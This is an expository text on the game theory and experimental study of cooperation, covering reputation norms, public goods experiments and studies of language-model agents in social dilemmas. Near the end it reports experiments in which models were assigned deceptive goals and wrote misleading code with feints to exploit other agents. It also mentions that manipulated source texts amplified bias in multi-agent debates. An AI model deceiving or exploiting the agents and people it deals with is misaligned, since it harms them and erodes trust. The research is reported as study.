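The simplest norm, called Scoring, makes players good if they cooperated and bad if they defected. Suppose everyone cooperates only with good partners, and observers assign the wrong reputation with a small probability χ. If a share g of players is good, the share after the next round is

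g(1 − χ) + (1 − g)χ.

This stays constant only at g = 1/2, however rare the errors are. A player who refuses to help a bad partner becomes bad too, and so does the next partner who refuses to help that player. The Stern Judging norm avoids this by also approving of defection against bad partners. Everyone who follows the strategy then deserves a good reputation whoever they meet, and g is 1 − χ.

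In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of 16 strategies and 256 norms in the donation game, where a player who helps gives up less than the recipient gains. Only eight combinations, now called the leading eight, produced high levels of cooperation and resisted invasion by other strategies. The table shows the reputation a player earns under each of the eight.

| Player's current reputation | Partner's reputation | If the player cooperates | If the player defects |
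|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

All eight norms let a good player defect against a bad partner without losing its reputation, because otherwise anyone who punished a defector would be marked as bad too. They differ on three cases, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. In one case, a good player cooperates with a bad one, and the norms differ on whether it should lose its reputation. The two opposed norms in Glass's dictator game differed on a similar question.

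### Judging others by one's own standard

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to norms based on both players' reputations and actions. Pairing these norms with the same 16 strategies gives 1,048,576 combinations. The researchers tested them in all prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games in which mutual cooperation produces the largest total payoff.

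With error rates of 2%, a group of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and much harder to invade than the rest. In all of them, players in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Their norms are also consistent, which means that when a player's partner follows the strategy, the player is judged good for doing what the strategy prescribes and bad for doing anything else. Under an inconsistent norm, some outsiders get a good reputation at least as often as the strategy's own followers do, so cooperating with good partners no longer favors the followers over those outsiders.

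The main theorem covers combinations under which nearly everyone cooperates and has a good reputation. It assumes that players never act by mistake and that errors of judgement are extremely rare. Such a combination resists every other strategy in all three kinds of game if and only if its norm is consistent and its strategy is a contrite version of the one above. Contrite players in bad standing cooperate with everyone, including bad partners. These conditions leave 256 combinations, including only one of the leading eight. All of the leading eight are stable in prisoner's dilemmas, but under four of them, cooperating with bad partners counts as good, which lets unconditional cooperators spread in stag hunts.

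Contrition matters when two players in bad standing meet. Take a snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 4, S = 2.5 and P = 0. If the norm is to defect in such a meeting, a player who defects gets P and then R, or 4 points over two rounds. A player who cooperates stays in bad standing but gets S twice, or 5 points, so contrite players can invade. If the norm is to show contrition by cooperating, a player who does so gets R twice, or 8 points. A player who defects gets T and then S, or 7.5 points, and so gains nothing by refusing to make amends.

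In another group of consistent combinations, players in bad standing instead restore their reputation by defecting against everyone. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people recover their standing by retaliating instead of apologising. These combinations are stable in all the stag hunts and snowdrift games, though not in every prisoner's dilemma. But the theorem applies to a population with a single norm. If members of a contrite community and an honour culture met, an act that restored a person's standing in their own group would confirm their bad standing in the other.

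### Private opinions

Most of these models also assume that everyone hears the same reputations. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, give formulas for cases where people hear different ones. If each observer independently thinks well of a player with probability r, two observers disagree about that player with probability 2r(1 − r), which is 18% at r = 0.9.

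Suppose everyone uses Stern Judging and cooperates only with partners they consider good. An observer then approves of a player only if both have the same opinion of the player's partner. Otherwise the observer thinks that the player mistreated a good partner or rewarded a bad one. If errors are very rare, r therefore settles where

r = 1 − 2r(1 − r).

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, but even a tiny error rate moves the population from 1 to near 1/2, where reputations are no more informative than coin tosses. Two observers can therefore share a norm completely and still condemn people the other approves of.

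Gossip can repair much of this damage. In the model, people sometimes adopt another person's opinions, and if each does so T times on average, disagreement shrinks by a factor of e^(−T). With a 2% error rate, the formulas imply that about 78% of players are in good standing at T = 0.5 and 94% at T = 1. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, a learning system that chose the population's norm could also sustain high cooperation, but it did worse when it observed fewer interactions.

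*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) cites earlier work by Taylor Kessinger and colleagues, who modelled groups that judge by different norms. In that model, cooperation could collapse when gossip about people stayed inside their own group.

### Reputation and group identity

Smit and Santos studied players who could consider both a partner's reputation and whether the partner belonged to their group. The population's norm could also include different standards for behaviour toward insiders and outsiders. One group contained 90% of the players, and the benefit of a donation was five times its cost.

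If the majority always defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members. A rough calculation suggests that a good reputation was worth too little to them. A reputation lasts until its owner next has a chance to donate, and in that time the owner is a recipient once on average. If only the minority rewards a good reputation, it is worth about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 that the donor gives up. A defecting minority did not prevent the majority from sustaining cooperation among its own members.

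Norms that ignored group identity led to fair outcomes, but not always to much cooperation. Some biased norms supported a stable arrangement in which members of the majority cooperated only with each other and the minority always defected. Other biased norms supported fair cooperation, because the players' strategies ignored group identity. But when Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents that learned by trial and error, some norms under which fair cooperation was stable did not consistently produce it, even when the benefit of cooperating was ten times the cost. Stern Judging and its close variants were the most reliable.

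### A few facts about a stranger

A party may know nothing about a stranger except a few past actions. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) model pairs of players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, each having seen a random sample of the other's past moves. In their model, a small fraction of the population follows fixed rules even when doing so is against their interest.

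Whether cooperation can last depends on the sizes of greed, T − R, and fear, P − S. If fear is larger, cooperation can last if each player sees at least two of the partner's past moves. Players cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. With our payoffs, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so constant defection is the only stable outcome, no matter how many moves players see, provided they respond only to what they see of the partner.

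This happens because a defection damages a player's record equally whoever the victim is. When greed is larger, a player therefore gains the most by defecting against partners who will probably cooperate. Players then treat partners with bad records better than partners with good ones, so a good record is no longer worth having.

Showing players both sides' moves in past encounters helps only if a defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. Here the defector gains 2 and the victim loses 3, so cooperation still fails. Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how their partner treated people who cooperated. Justified punishment then doesn't appear on anyone's record, but whoever keeps the records must know which moves count as cooperation.

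### What parties can agree on without sharing a norm

Parties with different ideas of fairness can still agree on a list of banned acts. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents receive such rules in plain language, for example "do not post toxic content", and can report each other for breaking them. The simplest version of this system removes every agent that another reports. In a competition, this gives agents a reason to accuse innocent rivals, so someone has to check the accusations. A list is easiest to agree on if it contains only acts that both sides already condemn, but it might then leave out borrowing idle computing time, if only one side objects to it.

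For acts that are not on the list, the parties can agree to ask questions before they retaliate. Suppose that after the third night the second agent wonders whether the first is a thief or honestly believed it could borrow. At δ = 0.9, retaliating against an honest partner brings 5 points that night and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14. Asking brings 3 points and then at least 2 a round, for a total of at least 21, even if the second agent ends up accepting the borrowing. If the first agent is a thief, asking brings 1 point less than retaliating. Asking is therefore better if the chance of an honest disagreement is above 1/8.

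A mediator can help once the parties are talking. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three language-model agents with incompatible social norms negotiate for ten rounds. One agent, for example, regarded midday silence as a spiritual necessity, while another wanted to hold a performance then. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, two of three runs stalled at around 5 on a ten-point scale of agreement, and the third passed 8 only occasionally. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three runs passed 8 and mostly ended between 9 and 10. Three runs are very few, though, and the fourth agent produced the agreement scores itself. Mediated debates may also be open to manipulation. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports that when agents with opposing ethical frameworks had to divide resources, interaction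 between them amplified the bias from manipulated source texts.

If no procedure settles the matter, one side can accept the other's norm. While our agents are in conflict, each gets 1 point a night. Either would gain by giving way, but each may hope that the other will do so first. The first agent loses 2 points by holding out for another night, but if the second then gives way, the first gets an extra 2/3 of a point in each later round, or 6 in total. It should hold out if it thinks the second has more than a 1/3 chance of giving way by the next night. The second agent loses only 1 point by waiting and could gain 9, so it should hold out if it thinks the first has more than a 1/9 chance of giving way. If each thinks the other is likely enough to give way, both hold out and the conflict continues.

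An agent can limit how much others exploit its flexibility by accepting only outcomes that some impartial principle supports. By this test, both players in the matching game should be willing to accept either B or S. The second agent could still refuse to let the first borrow its computing time if the first had no better argument than its own reading of the promise.

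## What people do in experiments

In the models so far, researchers chose which rules the players could follow and how common each rule was at the start. Laboratory experiments measure which rules people follow when they play for money. Many use a public goods game, in which four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so someone who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Each person ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

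### How common each type is

A person who contributes 10 tokens may be matching what they expect from the others, or may give 10 whatever the others do. To separate the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the strategy method. Each participant chose a single contribution and also filled in a table showing what they would give for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three gave the single amount they had chosen. Participants played only once, so a person who cared only about money had no reason to enter anything except zeros.

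Of the 44 students who took part in Zurich, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free-riders, who each entered zero in all 21 cases. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further. Only one person gave a fixed positive amount in every case, and it was one token.

Later experiments with the same method found similar shares. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, 44% of participants were conditional cooperators and 25% were free-riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reviewed 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. They found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but people who gave a substantial amount unconditionally were very rare.

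Prisoner's dilemmas give similar results. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* asked players what they expected their partner to do. In single encounters, less altruistic people cooperated while expecting defection in only 1.5% of their decisions, and more altruistic people did so in 2.8%. In repeated games, the figure was below 6% for both groups.

Kurzban and Houser found more unconditional cooperators. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, they classified 25% of their players as strong cooperators, who contributed most of their endowment whatever the others gave. Part of the difference may come from the method, since someone who gives generously in ordinary play may still enter a low number when filling in a table of what they would give if everyone else gave nothing.

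These figures also measure giving, not aggression, so we can infer little from them about how many people would refrain from robbing a stranger who might rob them.

It is also unclear how far the tables reflect a wish to be fair. Researchers have found about the same share of conditional cooperators among people who knew that their groupmates were computers, which they had little reason to treat fairly. Some participants may have misunderstood the game. But most people who match others' contributions one for one stop doing so in games where matching no longer benefits the group, which suggests that they understand the incentives quite well.

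Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) found that subjects returned cooperation more often when defecting would have gained them less or cost the other player more. The same person may therefore be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free-rider in another with different payoffs, so we should not read these percentages as shares of fixed human types.

### Why contributions decline

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall, although most people say they are willing to contribute if others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, investigated why. Their 140 participants filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others. They also played ten rounds, each in a new group, and estimated what the others would give before learning each round's result. Based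 on the tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders.

Most conditional cooperators matched the others only in part. In the 2001 experiment, just four of the 22 matched exactly, and only 12% of the entries in this group's tables were higher than the others' average. In the larger experiment, the average table was close to

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution.

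If everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions that start at 8 tokens fall to about 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and settle near 1.7.

The real decline was slower, at roughly 0.6 tokens a round, because people changed their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables had indicated. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated groups of perfect matchers who formed expectations as the participants had, contributions stayed near their starting level. When the simulated players used the participants' own tables instead, the decline closely followed the real one. Giving every simulated player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds. A group can therefore lose most of its cooperation without any free-riders, although free-riders speed up the decline.

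The same could happen between two parties that trade concessions. If each returns 90% of what it last received, about 35% of the original concession is left after ten exchanges, even though neither side has refused to reciprocate.

Two later experiments suggest that partial matching is only part of the explanation. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tracked people's strategies through a repeated game. A significant fraction of the conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and the reverse rarely happened. These people had become less willing to reciprocate, whereas Fischbacher and Gächter assumed that this willingness stayed the same.

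The other experiment, in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022), varied what players saw between rounds. If people reduce their contributions because others give too little, seeing the others' decisions should speed up the decline. Contributions fell only 0.9 percentage points a round faster when players saw those decisions than when they saw nothing, a difference that could easily have been chance. Information about payoffs made contributions fall faster. Many players may therefore have been learning that giving cost them money.

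James Andreoni showed in 1988 that contributions recover when a game restarts. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (2026) found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among borrowers in group lending schemes, whose cooperation declined over time and recovered at restarts. Learning alone has trouble explaining the recovery, because people who had learned that cooperation didn't benefit them would have had no reason to resume it, so both explanations probably hold for some people.

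### Repeated encounters

In a public goods game, a contributor can't punish one free-rider without also punishing everyone else. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can respond directly to the other, and the probability δ that the game continues should matter. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Most participants played many repeated games, each with a new partner.

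The table gives their estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round, for payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ. With experience, people learn to defect when the future is short and to cooperate when it is long. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that δ had only weak effects because their subjects played only one repeated game at each value of δ.

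Experience does not always lead people to the best outcome available. By the fifteenth game, first-round cooperation averaged 53% where steady cooperation could be an equilibrium and 17% where it could not. Steady cooperation could be an equilibrium in every game with δ of at least 0.75, yet cooperation rates there ranged from 0% to 87% in the seventh game.

Much of this variation depends on how sure a player must be of the partner before cooperating. Take our usual payoffs, with T = 5, and suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Compared with constant defection, playing grim trigger loses 1 point against a defector and, by the sums in the first section, gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) against another grim-trigger player. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if p(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p, or

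p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, the player has to be certain that the partner will cooperate. At δ = 0.6 an even chance is enough, at 0.75 a chance of one in five, and at 0.9 about one in 17. In the combined data, cooperation was rare when players needed more than an even chance, and it rose as the required confidence fell below that. The sucker's payoff S matters, although it does not appear in the condition for grim trigger, because people who doubt their partner care how much they would lose by cooperating in the first round with someone who defects.

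People also cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games with a known ending and the same average length, Dal Bó found. Cooperation tends to collapse near a known end, but defection rarely spreads all the way back to the first round. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), 94 people played up to 400 games of ten rounds each. Most learned to defect before the last round, and then gradually earlier. A significant minority kept cooperating to the end of each game as long as their partner did. Even a few such people can make the others unsure enough that defection doesn't spread back to the first round.

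### Leniency when mistakes are possible

In an earlier experiment without errors, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that constant defection and tit for tat accounted for most of what people did. But tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied what people do when mistakes are common. Their 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 7/8. In the main versions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and the partner could not tell whether a defection was intended. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version.

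When cooperation was worth only 3 points to the partner, no cooperative equilibrium existed, and people cooperated 32% of the time. In the other versions, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

Subjects were much slower to retaliate than in games without errors. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% without errors. Many said in a questionnaire that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt. This was often reasonable. Suppose half of all partners always intend to cooperate and half always intend to defect. If a partner defects after three rounds of cooperation, there is still a 98% chance that the partner meant to cooperate. If the partner defects in the first round, the chance is 12.5%.

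The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. Tit for two tats, which would have won Axelrod's first tournament, was among them. Some players then returned to cooperation and others never did. These players counted defections instead of forgiving at random, as generous tit for tat does. Few used win-stay, lose-shift, even in the version where it was an equilibrium. That strategy cooperates right after both sides have defected, which the researchers had expected people to find strange.

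No strategy was used by more than 30% of players in any version of the experiment, and a substantial number of players always defected, even where this earned little. A newcomer would have trouble working out the best reply to such a mix of strategies. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists a successful 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues.

### Partners who never retaliate

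All these players could withdraw their cooperation, but a few experiments test what happens when one party refuses to withdraw it. In *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (1965), Shure, Meeker and Hansford had people share a communication channel with a programmed partner. Either side could dominate the channel and drive the other off it with what the subjects believed was an electric shock. The pacifist partner kept claiming a fair share of the channel but never used the shock, even after receiving one. Most subjects went on dominating the channel, and some who had not planned to dominate it began to.

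This is closer to aggression than anything in a public goods game, and the result counts against pacifism. The pacifist removed its partner's fear but not the partner's greed, so it had to rely on the partner's conscience. The result counts less against the view that one should refrain from aggression toward everyone, because that view allows self-defence.

Consistent generosity has worked better in groups. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied people who contribute in every round regardless of what others do. Some people did this without any prompting from the researchers. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that their presence led the others to contribute more, and more often. Weber and Murnighan found that the consistent contributors did not appear to lose by it and often gained.

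Fischbacher and Gächter's average table shows how one contributor can have this effect. Suppose one member of a group always gives 20 tokens and each of the other three gives x according to the table. Then

x = 0.956 + 0.425 × (20 + 2x)/3,

which gives x ≈ 5.3, compared with 1.7 in a group without the consistent contributor. The other three then earn about 29 tokens a round instead of 21. But the consistent contributor earns only about 14, and would break even only if the others gave almost 11 each. Whether such a person is a sucker therefore depends on how strongly the others respond. The people in Weber and Murnighan's groups must have responded more strongly than the Zurich table implies, or had payoffs that made contributing cheaper.

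Another difference is that the pacifist had one partner, who could take more by ignoring its restraint, while the consistent contributor had several. Many of them were probably conditional cooperators who were unsure about each other, and one member's steady contributions gave the others a reason to expect more from the group.

### Announced concessions

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy between these two approaches for ending the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other side says, and invites a concession in return without demanding one. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. Throughout, the initiator keeps enough weapons to defend itself and answers any attempt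 to exploit the concession with a limited response.

A small concession can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose two parties are stuck in mutual defection at δ = 0.9, and one announces that it will hold back for two rounds. It loses 1 point in the first round. If the other side cooperates from the second round on, both get 3 points a round instead of 1, a gain of 18. If not, the initiator loses another 0.9 and goes back to defecting. The concession is worth making if the chance of a lasting response is above about one in ten.

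Experimenters have tested Osgood's idea with programmed partners. In Pilisuk and Skolnick's (1968) disarmament game, subjects cooperated more with programmed partners that made conciliatory moves than ordinary players did with each other. The same was true of partners that matched the subject's last move. In experiments by Lindskold and Collins (1978), subjects cooperated more with a partner that announced its cooperative moves, carried them out and answered exploitation than with one that played tit for tat.

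Osgood's method, GRIT, differs from pacifism mainly in that a partner who exploits a concession loses the ones that would have followed. Unlike tit for tat, it also makes the first move out of a conflict. Two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting will never do this. Announcing the concession matters too, because an unexplained one could look like a mistake or weakness. But students playing for small sums risk far less than a government that gives up weapons, so these experiments provide little evidence about how large a first concession should be.

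### One partner against the group

People may also cooperate because those around them do. In the models of norm internalisers described earlier, people are assumed to follow the majority, while a tit-for-tat player responds only to the partner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation Driven by Reciprocity, Not Conformity* describes three online experiments in which Angelo Romano and Daniel Balliet tested which influence is stronger.

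In one of them, 704 people each worked on an imaginary spaceship crash with five groupmates, who were actually programmed by the researchers. This task was meant to make participants feel part of a group. The group then played with an outside partner, also programmed. In each round, a group member and the partner each received 100 tickets and decided how many to give to the other. Every ticket given away doubled in value. If both gave everything, each ended with 200 tickets. If both kept everything, each had 100. If only one gave everything and the other kept everything, the one who kept everything had 300. The real participant went last, after seeing how the partner and each groupmate had treated each other.

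People gave more when their partner had been generous, and also when their groupmates had been. When the two conflicted, the partner's conduct mattered more. Participants gave more to a cooperative partner whom their group had treated badly than to an uncooperative partner whom their group had treated well. The result was the same in additional experiments with a stronger group norm. This favours reciprocity, at least when people can see exactly how the partner behaves. The groupmates were also strangers who could not punish participants for acting differently from the group, as real groups often can.

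### When people see only the total

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), groups of three people and one programmed member played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each member had 100 tokens per round, and the four split 1.5 times the total contribution equally. The programmed member contributed everything, matched the group's previous average or contributed nothing. The researchers told some groups it was an AI and let the others believe it was human. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not who had given what, so they lacked the information that Romano and Balliet's participants relied on.

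The final sample contained 236 people. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Labelling the group as AI or human made almost no difference. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out any gap larger than 5. Leaving out the 44 participants who doubted what they had heard about the group did not change the main result.

The programmed member's strategy had little effect either. People contributed 2.8 tokens less when the programmed member matched the average, and 1.1 tokens more when it gave nothing, than when it always gave everything. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect subtle effects.

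This is compatible with Weber and Murnighan's result, because people who saw only the total couldn't tell whether it came from one steady contributor or from everyone giving a moderate amount. The programmed member could therefore raise the total but not set a visible example. People also responded only weakly to the total. Each extra token that a person had given in the last round predicted 0.28 more in the next, compared with 0.14 for what others had given. A party that hopes to win others over by consistent restraint therefore has to make sure that those others can see who is showing it.

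After the public goods game, each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed was a member of their group. Participants were more likely to cooperate if they or their groups had contributed more, and again the label made no clear difference. The results might change if people could identify the AI's contributions or if AIs outnumbered the people. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines than they did with humans. The gap closed only when players could both reward and punish each other.

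## What AI agents do

Language models have to decide for themselves when to cooperate, whereas the machine players in the last section followed rules that researchers had written. Independent reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error only from their own rewards, tended to learn defection in single encounters, while earlier language models were unusually forgiving in repeated ones.

Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models in CoopEval, the experiments in which contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before it answered and one that did not. Each made about 8,600 decisions, playing with the others and with copies of itself in four games:

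- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- A public goods game for three players, in which a contributor loses half a point and gives each of the others half a point.
- A trust game. If the first player invests and the second shares the proceeds, each gets 10 points. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.
- The traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, and $2 then moves from the player who named the higher price to the one who named the lower. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.

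The researchers told every model to maximise its own total points.

### With and without a mechanism

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half its decisions, but in only a fifth of those in the public goods game. The non-reasoning models Qwen3-30B and the simpler Gemini also defected, although earlier studies had linked defection to models trained to reason.

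The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved under each mechanism. On this scale, players get 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation: the partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation: also the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | not tested |
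| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and players saw the last three rounds. Steady cooperation was an equilibrium, since grim trigger needs a δ of only 1/2 with these prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round. Models cooperated less when they had fuller records, even though these should have helped by letting a player tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Long histories may confuse the models.

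The models' cooperation also hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the expected length of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with δ between 0.7 and 0.9. Cooperation is an equilibrium throughout this range, but it is much riskier at the low end. Against a partner who plays either grim trigger or constant defection, cooperating is worthwhile at δ = 0.7 only if the chance of grim trigger is at least 43%, compared with 11% at δ = 0.9. Experienced human players respond strongly to this difference. In the reputation games, models even cooperated somewhat more when the expected future was shorter, although a player that cooperates to protect its record should cooperate less.

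For mediators and contracts, the models had to write the terms themselves. Each model proposed a version, all of them voted, and the winning version applied to the whole group, so one good proposal was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and those of the other models between 50% and 67%.

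Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. But the gains from contracts were uneven. The simpler Gemini averaged 114% of what it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous, averaged 56%.

### Selection for higher scores

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, the switching eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and everyone's payoffs fell. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection favoured models that used the mechanism well, and nearly all the remaining play was cooperative. Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest score in the public goods game with contracts and ended with the second-lowest, much as Axelrod's one successful exploiter did well at first and then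 declined.

This is especially encouraging for repetition, which needs no outside party. But the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. Constant defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so a population that began with mostly defectors might have kept defecting.

### Partners with a good record

In the reputation games, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

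One possible reason is that a cooperative record marks a partner as easy to exploit. This fits the trust game, where the second player gains 10 points by defecting on an investor and 2 otherwise, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains 1 point whatever the partner does.

Timing may explain more of it. Players had no record only in the first round, so by the time a model met a partner with a record, it had seen other players defect and might have had a defection on its own record. A model that grew more pessimistic as the game went on would produce the same pattern, even if a partner's cooperative record did not make it less likely to cooperate. The models' stated reasons support this explanation. In the reputation games, 58% of them mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, and none appealed to reciprocity.

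### The instruction to maximise points

A model that obeys an instruction to maximise its own points has to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The 7% figure therefore shows that recent models can identify a dominant choice and follow instructions, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger without being told to maximise their points.

The instruction also affects what we can conclude from the cooperation under the mechanisms. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly their own payoffs and equilibrium logic, and almost never social norms or a dislike of inequality. Such cooperation should last as long as it benefits the model. This supports the defenders of reciprocity and of enforcement, but it does not test the view that one should refrain from aggression toward everyone, because the instruction leaves out concern for the other side.

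Firms may well give their agents similar instructions, so the set-up is realistic for our two software agents. Other researchers have made models more cooperative by giving them a considerate persona, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that this works only if users or developers choose to use one.

### Models that read each other's programs

In Glass's dictator game, a language model interpreted strategies that a person had written. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write the strategies as well, but first tested how well the models could read them. They gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had replaced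 every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

This accuracy would be high enough for Gauthier's constrained maximisers, which cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate. If everyone reads a partner's disposition correctly 88% of the time, two constrained maximisers recognise each other in 77% of their meetings (0.88 × 0.88), and an exploiter fools a constrained maximiser in 11% of theirs (0.12 × 0.88). The first rate is about 7.3 times the second. With our usual payoffs, constraint is worthwhile once constrained maximisers make up about 9% of the population.

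Real partners would be harder to assess, though, because none of the programs in the test had a reason to disguise itself. The test also measured only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, so PrudentBot would count as uncooperative even though it cooperates with other PrudentBots.

In the main experiment, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs for both players. The programs could read each other's code and played ten rounds. Both sides then saw the results and the code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times. Each agent had one of three goals. Selfish agents aimed to maximise their score. Cooperative agents aimed to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents could mislead the other side, including through how they wrote their code.

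All three types of agent generally scored best with a cooperative partner. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, because the cooperative agents wrote many defences into their programs. Deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, yet they did not score much better than their opponents. An agent can therefore rule out exploiting others without becoming easy to exploit.

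Whether such agents survived selection depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined which emerged. In the Coin Game, which is played on a grid, selfish agents took over whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while cooperation on a grid takes more planning. These results come from ten runs with one model.

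The programs relied most on reading the other side's code in the first of the ten games. After that, they relied much less on the code and came to rely on how the other side had behaved in earlier games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat.

### Human-like groups with different members

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could stand in for people in experiments on cooperation. It repeated a large experiment in which each person played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours on a network. A player earned 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting on a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The researchers tried nine openly available models on a grid of 625 players and called the two moves "green"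 and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

The models differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Llama 4 came closest to the human group, with cooperation that fell early and then levelled off. As in the human experiment, it cooperated about as much on the grid as on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. Since the researchers picked the best match out of nine, some of this resemblance may be luck.

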